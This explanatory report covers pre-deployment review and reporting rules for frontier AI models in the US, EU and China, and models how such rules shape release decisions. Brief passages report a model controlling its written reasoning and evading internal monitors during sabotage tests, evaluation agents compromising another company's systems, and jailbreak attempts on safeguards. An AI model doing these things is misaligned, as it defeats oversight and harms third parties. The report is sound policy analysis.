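# Pre-deployment review and reporting rules and the release of frontier AI models

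## What counts as a release, and what could a rule change?

Under pre-deployment review and reporting rules, governments ask AI developers to have their most capable models tested, or to disclose what they know about the risks, before releasing the models to users. Rule-makers hope that fewer dangerous models will reach the public, but developers can also respond by releasing a different model, waiting a few months, or offering the same model to fewer people. Several of these responses can look alike to outsiders, and telling them apart requires a careful definition of "release", because developers rarely release a model all at once.

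The rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are built. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising contracts. Legislators need criteria they can check, so they define frontier models by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or tested capability.

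### From finished training to open weights

GPT-6 Astra, which the US company OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is a useful example. At the end of training, a developer has a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to get access from someone who can.

The developer's own staff usually get access first, a step called internal deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch", and employees used it to edit video and to track down a memory bottleneck in the company's software. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards, states that Astra had to pass evaluations that could block its internal use, that a restricted period came before wider availability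 as a coding agent, and that a monitoring system could page staff who could stop a job. Withdrawal is easy at this stage because the company controls every copy, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new controls.

Outsiders see very little of how developers use their models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public use, which draws scrutiny and often leads companies to fix problems once they become visible, with internal use, which produces no such signals. Harm can also occur without a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that agents running one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations compromised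 the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Astra was not involved, but a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the incident.

The next step is trusted access, in which the developer opens the model only to organisations or users that it or a government has approved. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions back for a small group of testers. Within days of launch, Astra was therefore at two steps at once, open to the paying public for most work but only to those testers for work that could help an attacker.

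Public access of this sort is hosted. Users send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and the weights never leave those servers, so the developer can still switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people" and could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that access was off for all customers by the evening of 13 June. Anthropic later restored it.

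OpenAI has taken Astra no further than this. It keeps the weights whether people use ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the programming interface. The remaining step would be to release the weights for download, known as open weights, after which nobody could recall the copies. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranges forms of release on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and observes that downloadable models are hard to track and that users can more easily weaken or disable their safety controls. A developer may try to restrict downloads to approved people, but recipients can pass the files on.

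For this reason the order of the steps matters. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that developers host a model first, while they look for dangerous features and can still update it or shut it down, and release the weights only if they are confident that the systemic risk is minimal. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it released in four sizes over nine months. The plan can fail if the weights leak during the hosted period. Solaiman records that this happened to the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI began hosting it.

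Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, competitors can keep using systems they trained on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic built filters into Fable 5 partly to prevent this, reasoning that near-frontier capabilities could otherwise spread without safeguards.

### Three kinds of rule

The most forceful way for governments to intervene in this sequence is review with power to refuse. A government or an approved outside body examines the model before release and may forbid the release, much as drug regulators do with medicines. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that this review should be mandatory and that a model that fails it should stay off the market. He complains that even the bills in Congress that provide for outside auditors don't require anyone to decide, before launch, whether to block a model.

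A government can also review a model without having the power to block its release. Officials test the model, tell the developer what they found, and perhaps help choose its early users, but the company decides whether to release it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is an example. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and the order's text expressly rules out interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing.

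A reporting duty requires the developer to publish information about a model's risks and tests, or send it to an authority. The developer may then release the model without examination or consent. In California, for example, developers must publish a transparency report with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

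Each kind of rule also needs a starting point, and that choice determines which of the steps above the rule covers. The 30-day period in the June order comes before trusted access. California's duty applies to "deploying" a model. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines this as making the model available to a third party, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. Staff use therefore does not count as deployment, although large developers must separately assess the catastrophic risk from it. A rule that began only at public access would miss a model released only to selected customers.

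The three kinds are distinct on paper, but people dispute where the American arrangements fall. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes the position in late November 2026 as largely voluntary at federal level, with mandatory bills not yet law and several states imposing their own duties. Conner (2026), writing in October before the administration had published its framework, calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Sexton argues that the White House already has a standing veto through executive orders and export controls. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lends both views some support, because a developer that has watched officials shut down a rival's product within a day may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process with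 technical grounds, which it says the directive lacked.

### What makes a release risky

A release is risky if the model could contribute to severe harm and either tests show its safeguards to be inadequate or nobody has tested them. Both conditions are necessary because a weak model without safeguards may be a nuisance but gives a would-be attacker little help, and a very capable model may be safe to offer if its safeguards hold.

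Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why capability alone is not an adequate test, because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and signs of distillation. The classifiers pass these requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards and, working with the US government, gave access only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. Opening Mythos 5 to everyone would have made it much more dangerous without changing its capability. Restricting who could use it reduced some of the risk that the classifiers address in Fable 5.

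OpenAI similarly reports that its more capable model was harder to misuse. In the company's September account, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into disallowed cyber assistance, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Both the test and the figures are OpenAI's own, and some of its other findings are less favourable. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could, which makes safeguards that rely on reading that reasoning less useful with Astra. Astra also sometimes got past internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

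Risk managers in other industries assess a product, add protections and assess it again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds the same sequence in guidance for frontier AI, and reports that companies mostly start from capability thresholds and apply them unevenly. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold. Others require stricter protections at that point. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI may release a model with "High" capability once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

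The word "inadequate" in the definition is hard to apply. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a method that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. As Anthropic understood it, the June directive was then prompted by a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities already known to defenders. The company objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that a standard that rejected a model for this would halt almost every frontier release.

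Whether Fable 5 was a risky release depends on that argument. If any successful jailbreak makes safeguards inadequate, practically every frontier release is risky and the category doesn't distinguish between releases. It is useful only with a stated threshold, such as a jailbreak that gives real help with a severe attack beyond what people could get elsewhere. California's legislators took a step toward such a threshold. Their definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's comparison was with other AI models, so that exclusion would not settle its case.

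The judgement also depends on how the model is released. Filters on the developer's servers protect a hosted model, but they do not apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The same model, with the same test results, can therefore be acceptable to release as a hosted service but risky to release with open weights.

### What a rule could change

Suppose that without any rule developers would release ten frontier models in a year, three of them risky. The numbers are invented. A rule arrives, and developers deal with the three in one of these ways, all within the same year:

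| What developers do with the three risky models | All releases | Risky releases |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold them | 7 | 0 |
| Replace them with three safe models | 10 | 0 |
| Replace them with three equally risky models | 10 | 3 |
| Release them unchanged, some months later | 10 | 3 |
| Release them with safeguards that pass testing | 10 | 0 |
| Release them to approved users only | 10 | 0 to 3, depending on who gets in and what they can do |

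The complaint that "the rule only changes which models are released" is ambiguous, as the two rows on replacement show. If safe models replace risky ones, the rule is working as intended. If the replacements are just as risky but fall outside the rule, because they are below a threshold or are released in a form it does not mention, the public gains nothing.

Delay is harder to score because its effect depends on what other people do with the extra time. An unchanged model poses much the same danger in September as it would have in June, so if nobody uses the months between, only the release date changes. In one case where people did use the time, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5, to selected defenders in April 2026. They worked on securing critical software while the company built the safeguards for Fable 5.

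Stronger safeguards and narrower access also have drawbacks. Anthropic admits that its classifiers catch harmless requests, and researchers who ask Fable 5 about most topics in biology get an answer from the older model, so the new model has not really been released to them. Restricting access also concentrates the benefits among those the developer or a government chooses, a concern that Solaiman weighs against the reduction in misuse.

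In practice, developers combine these responses. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened the safeguards and limited the advanced cyber functions to a few testers. It attributed all of this to its own framework. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies have voluntarily held models back. A model may therefore be missing from the market even though no rule kept it off.

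The total number of releases is ten in five of the six rows, whether three risky models reached users or none did. It drops to seven only when developers withhold three models outright, and it would also drop to seven if those models had been harmless.

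## What do the rules require before a release?

China's rules are the only ones in force in late 2026 that require a developer to satisfy the authorities before opening a model to the public. California and the European Union require developers to produce documents by the time of release, but nobody has to approve the documents. The US federal government tests models by agreement with developers, and American lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether a developer could safely decline.

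### State reporting laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. The law's text in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

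The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer only has to give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to get in touch. A large developer must also include the catastrophic risk summaries and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by including all this in a system card.

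The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Normally every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services one document that the public does not receive: a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

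SB 53 comes closest to restricting releases by requiring each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, point out that these commitments are legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that had promised to hold a model back until its safeguards passed a test would therefore break the law by releasing it early. However, the company writes its own promise and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine for one violation is also only 0.2% of the revenue at which the stricter duties begin.

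New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, instead of the 15 days California generally allows. The governor's office said when she signed the act that fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

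Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside tests but decided against it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An early version of RAISE required third-party evaluation, but the provision met fierce opposition and was dropped before the bill was signed. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois's SB 315, which the state had recently approved when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026, does make third-party evaluation mandatory.

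Illinois developers therefore can't rely on their own tests alone. Still, requiring an evaluation is weaker than requiring a model to pass one, and CSIS groups SB 315 with the other light-touch state laws, which centre on a published framework, risk assessment and mitigation. California's SB 1047 went the furthest of the state bills and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement.

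Congress could still override some of these rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House discussion draft from June 2026 that would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment. Courts might have to decide which category covers a requirement to file a report at launch.

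### The European Model Report

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act applies once a developer places the model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Kodama and Chen note that the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can grant a waiver. CSIS adds that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and that its rules cover more kinds of risk than any US state law, including large-scale manipulation.

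Developers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of these models. A Code of Practice sets out one way to do so, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies, and it may face more requests for information.

Under the Code, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report describes the model and its intended behaviour, gives the developer's reasons for judging the systemic risks acceptable, documents the tests and safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public in Europe sees a summary at most, whereas in California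 officials and the public read the same published report.

According to Kodama and Chen, the Code expects evaluators to have enough access to judge the risk, which may include a version of the model with minimal guardrails. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

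The AI Office does not approve the Model Report, so a developer can launch without waiting for an answer. But signatories commit to deciding for themselves before release whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission has stronger powers after release. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the Act, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

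### Testing by agreement in Washington

Federal testing began with agreements between individual companies and the Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after public release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now runs the tests, and by June 2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company. CAISI also has no formal authorisation from Congress. The House draft would authorise it and provide $100 million a year for three years.

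Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a classified layer of review. It appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies, and can help officials choose the trusted partners that receive it after the voluntary review of up to 30 days. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

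The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished by early August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would show it only to participating companies. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from people who attended briefings on 4 August and described them to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible.

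Open models are outside the framework, which states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. Federal reviewers therefore have no set role in releases of open models, which nobody can reverse. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short to identify the risks.

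Outsiders cannot easily check who takes part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings might not opt in, because they knew too little about the terms. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models were covered.

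Six companies have also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. When it was signed on 29 September, NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they would introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. These deadlines concern how companies supervise their models, and a company that missed them would not have to postpone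 a release.

### Is federal review a licence in practice?

Critics from different political camps argue that the federal arrangements amount to licensing, whatever the order's wording. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar charge in June, before the framework existed. Conner develops the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step creates a licence but argues that together the steps do. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.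 Conner thinks every developer now takes part under an implicit threat.

The White House denies that companies need government permission to release a model. When Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light" for its wider launch, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The law firm WilmerHale reads the order the same way in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, finding no licensing requirement, mandatory safety testing or veto. The firm expects that the voluntary terms may be added to government procurement standards and contracts, which would make them harder to refuse for a company that wanted federal business.

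The official's main evidence was the order's denial of any licensing requirement, but that clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. It does not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law, and the order's closing provisions preserve agencies' existing powers. Under those provisions, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the denial. The June directive to Anthropic was based on export controls, a separate power that the clause does not affect.

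That separate power may be weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export-control law does not easily fit restrictions on access to a hosted model. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had already rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. A commentary in Just Security argues that a formal licensing scheme would require existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block a scheme that had neither.

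The White House has the better case on the legal text. No law obliges a developer to submit a model to federal review, and no official has a general power to refuse a release. Conner's case is about behaviour. OpenAI says it limited its launch at the government's request, which shows that a request can change the terms of a release, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The directive to Anthropic is only indirect evidence of that, because it followed a report that the safeguards of a model already on sale could be bypassed, not a refusal to take part in a review. A developer would also gain little from winning in court months later if its product had been off the market in the meantime.

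### Power to stop a release

China's rules require a review before public release. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase the authorities apply broadly to public chatbots. The article sets no computing threshold. Before launch, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials examine the material, and the provider can't lawfully open the service unless they accept its filing. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service.

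The Chinese assessment mainly covers different dangers from the American and European rules. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on what providers should test, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions on matters such as political content, discrimination and infringement of rights. When people check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad.

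An American bill would create a comparable power for national security risks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations under which developers would give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again after substantial modifications. Developers would also give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so its review would be broader than the cyber benchmark in the June order.

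The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend the review only once, for another 30. A developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an indefinite wait, but an agency with too few testers would let models through by default. The NSA's power would be closer to a veto if it could recommend removing a capability, which could make a launch pointless, and not just changes that would delay the launch, such as strengthening a filter.

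Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight and that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. The House referred the bill to two committees, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported in July. The Act would create an emergency power over running systems but would not require routine examination before launch.

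The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Required before release | Who sees the result | Can officials refuse release? | Penalty and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report, at the latest on release; published framework for large developers | Public, with redactions | No | Up to $1 million per violation; in force since 1 January 2026 |
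| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Public, with redactions | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model developers | Framework and risk assessment, with compulsory third-party evaluation | Public sees the framework | No; evaluation is required, approval is not | Approved by June 2026 |
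| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation; model placed on the EU market | Risk assessment and mitigation; Model Report from signatories | AI Office; public sees a summary at most | Not beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| CAISI agreements | Major new models from five companies | Access for testing, by agreement | CAISI and the developer | No | None; voluntary |
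| Executive Order 14409 and framework | NSA finding on cyber capability; closed models only | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees | Government and the developer | No, though critics see a licence in practice | None; order signed 2 June 2026, framework completed by early August |
| White House accord | Signature by the company | Nothing tied to a release | Company board and external auditor | No | None; voluntary, with milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
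| China's Interim Measures | Public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Internet regulator; public sees a list of filed services | Yes, by not accepting the filing | Warning to suspension of service; in force since 15 August 2023 |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Covered models, new or substantially modified | NSA review of 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | NSA and the developer | In effect, until the developer follows the recommendations; not if the NSA misses the deadline | Introduced 10 November 2026; not law |

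## How could review or reporting alter a developer's decision?

A developer with a finished model will normally release it if the revenue it expects exceeds the costs it expects. Four costs matter here. Liability is what the company may have to pay people whom the model harms. Reputation covers the customers and goodwill it would lose after an accident or an embarrassing test result. Compliance is the work of meeting a rule, and delay is the sales that the company gives up while the model waits. If somebody can refuse the release, the developer also has to allow for the chance that it earns nothing. The expected value of a release is then

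*V* = *a* × (*R* − *L* − *P* − *D*) − *C*

where *a* is the probability that the developer may release the model, *R* is revenue, *L* liability, *P* loss of reputation, *D* the cost of delay and *C* the cost of compliance. *C* stands outside the bracket because the developer pays it even if the answer is no. With no rule in force, *a* is 1 and *C* is zero.

Even if a release has a positive *V*, the developer may choose a different one, because it usually has several options. Suppose a developer has a risky model. It could release the model as built, release it later with better safeguards, or release a somewhat weaker variant that the rule doesn't cover. The figures below are invented and show *V* in millions of dollars.

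| Option | No rule | Reporting duty | Review with power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as built | 750 | 595 | 187 |
| Add safeguards, then release | 650 | 645 | 511 |
| Release a variant outside the rule | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Released as built, the model brings in 1,000, less 150 for liability and 100 for reputational costs, which leaves 750. Adding safeguards reduces revenue to 850 because they block some paying uses, and the delay costs 100, but liability and reputational costs fall to 50 each, which leaves 650. The variant brings in 800, less a combined 220 for liability and reputational costs, which leaves 580. With no rule, the company releases the model as built because that option earns the most.

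The reporting duty costs only 5 in paperwork, but the company would also have to publish poor test results. That would cost it another 150 if it released the model as built, so it adds safeguards. Under review, an application costs 20 in compliance and 60 in delay, and the company puts its chance of approval at 30% for the model as built and 90% with safeguards. Its best choice is to release the variant, which the review rule doesn't cover and which may be nearly as dangerous as the original. In this example, the strictest rule, review, therefore leads to a worse release than the reporting duty does. If review also covered the variant, and the variant had the same 30% chance of approval as the model as built, the company would add safeguards.

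A reporting duty therefore works mainly through *L* and *P*. Fines as small as California's hardly matter at this scale, so the duty's effect depends on whether customers, courts, insurers and journalists react to what the developer publishes. Review with the power to refuse a release lowers *a* and raises *D* and *C*.

Review without that power formally leaves *a* at 1 and adds some work and delay. But a developer may suspect that officials would find another way to stop it, and Conner thinks American developers now suspect this. Even an unlikely threat can change the decision. If a voluntary review cost the company in the example 20 in compliance and 30 in lost sales, the company would add safeguards if it thought there was more than about a 14% chance that officials would block the model as built.

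### When a reviewer can refuse

Developers consider the reviewer's likely answer when they choose what to submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this choice mathematically, mainly to explain how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes mistakes. The "agenda" is the set of products that reach the regulator, and it is "endogenous" because firms choose those products.

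In one model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, though neither knows its true quality. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results are public, before it applies for approval or gives up. Tests and applications cost money. Both sides prefer better products, but the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's.

A numerical example that fits their assumptions shows where the errors come from. Let quality be the chance that the product passes any one test. A quarter of firms have strong private evidence, equivalent to 3 passes in 8 earlier trials. The others have weak evidence, equivalent to 2 in 8. The regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.39. After one public pass, a strong firm's record is 4 in 9, or 0.44, which meets the threshold, while a weak firm's is 3 in 9, or 0.33, which falls short. The regulator sees only the single pass, so it can't tell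 the two kinds of firm apart.

Suppose also that a test costs 0.004 on this scale and an application 0.206. The model then has an equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning, in which about 95% of the weak firms that fail their first test give up, while the strong firms that fail try again. About 48% of the weak firms that pass their first test apply at once, as do all the strong firms that pass. The regulator refuses a fifth of these applications at random, which is just enough to discourage the remaining weak firms from applying at once. Of every 100 such applications, it approves 80, about 39 of which fall short of the standard, and refuses 20, about 10 of which deserved approval.

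Much of the effect of refusal is thus on products that firms never submit. Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. In their records of American drug development, firms had submitted only 2,789 of 16,723 candidates to the FDA. Many of the others would have failed even without a regulator, so the gap doesn't measure deterrence, but it does show how little we could learn from a count of refusals.

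A higher approval standard reduces wrong approvals and increases wrong refusals. When applying is expensive, the regulator takes an application as a sign that the firm is confident, so it approves more readily and lets through more bad products. A burdensome review of AI models could have the same effect if officials assumed that only developers with safe models would apply.

The analogy with AI is weakest on the firm's incentives. In Carpenter and Ting's analysis, the firm earns more from a better product, so evidence of poor quality also lowers the profit it expects. With a frontier model, customers may be paying for the dangerous ability itself. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities is valuable to both defenders and attackers. Its developer has more reason to submit it for approval than a drug company has to submit a drug that barely works, so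 it may be harder to deter submissions of the worst models than of the worst drugs.

A related question is how much testing a developer will pay for. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, and who pays for research that everyone can see. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As results arrive, both update their shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The applicant stops when the estimate is high enough to win approval, or so low that more research isn't worth the money.

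How confident an evaluator must be before it approves a product depends on its powers. If the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, the evaluator accepts once it expects approval to be better than refusal. If a good product brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 9, it must be 90% confident that the product is good, and if the loss is 99, it must be 99% confident. An evaluator that can keep asking for evidence will demand more confidence than this, because it doesn't pay for the tests, and applicants who expect this give up sooner. An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance does best to choose a more lenient one than it would otherwise apply, so that more applicants persist. Henry and Ottaviani find that this commitment makes both sides better off.

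Reviewers of American models have made no such public commitment. According to the June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to be licensed. If Henry and Ottaviani are right, developers will abandon borderline models earlier under such reviewers than under a published standard, including some models that further testing would have shown to be safe.

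Their results also provide an argument against strong reviewers in general. If research were free and waiting cost nothing, a committed evaluator would make no errors, and an applicant in control would get too many bad products approved. If research or delay is costly, this ranking largely reverses. Applicants then give up too early under every arrangement, especially when the evaluator has more power. The evaluator may even approve too few bad products, because catching the last few costs more than it saves.

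But Henry and Ottaviani measure welfare by adding up the applicant's and the evaluator's gains and losses. Harm to anyone else counts only if the evaluator treats it as its own loss. If a model could help someone kill many people, the harm to others would be so large that Henry and Ottaviani's result might not apply.

Developers can also change what they show the reviewer. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, analysed government agencies whose overseer can only veto new regulations and can observe only some of the work behind them. Such oversight can improve the regulations, but the agencies put too much effort into the work the overseer sees and too little into the rest. A developer that knows which cyber tests to expect has a similar reason to train its model to refuse those particular requests and to spend less on monitoring users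 after launch.

A developer may also choose which version of the model to submit. In the experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample before an evaluator judged their results. They manipulated the sample much as theory predicted, but the evaluators' behaviour departed significantly from the predictions. The risk of such selection is presumably why US officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form.

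### Twenty candidate models

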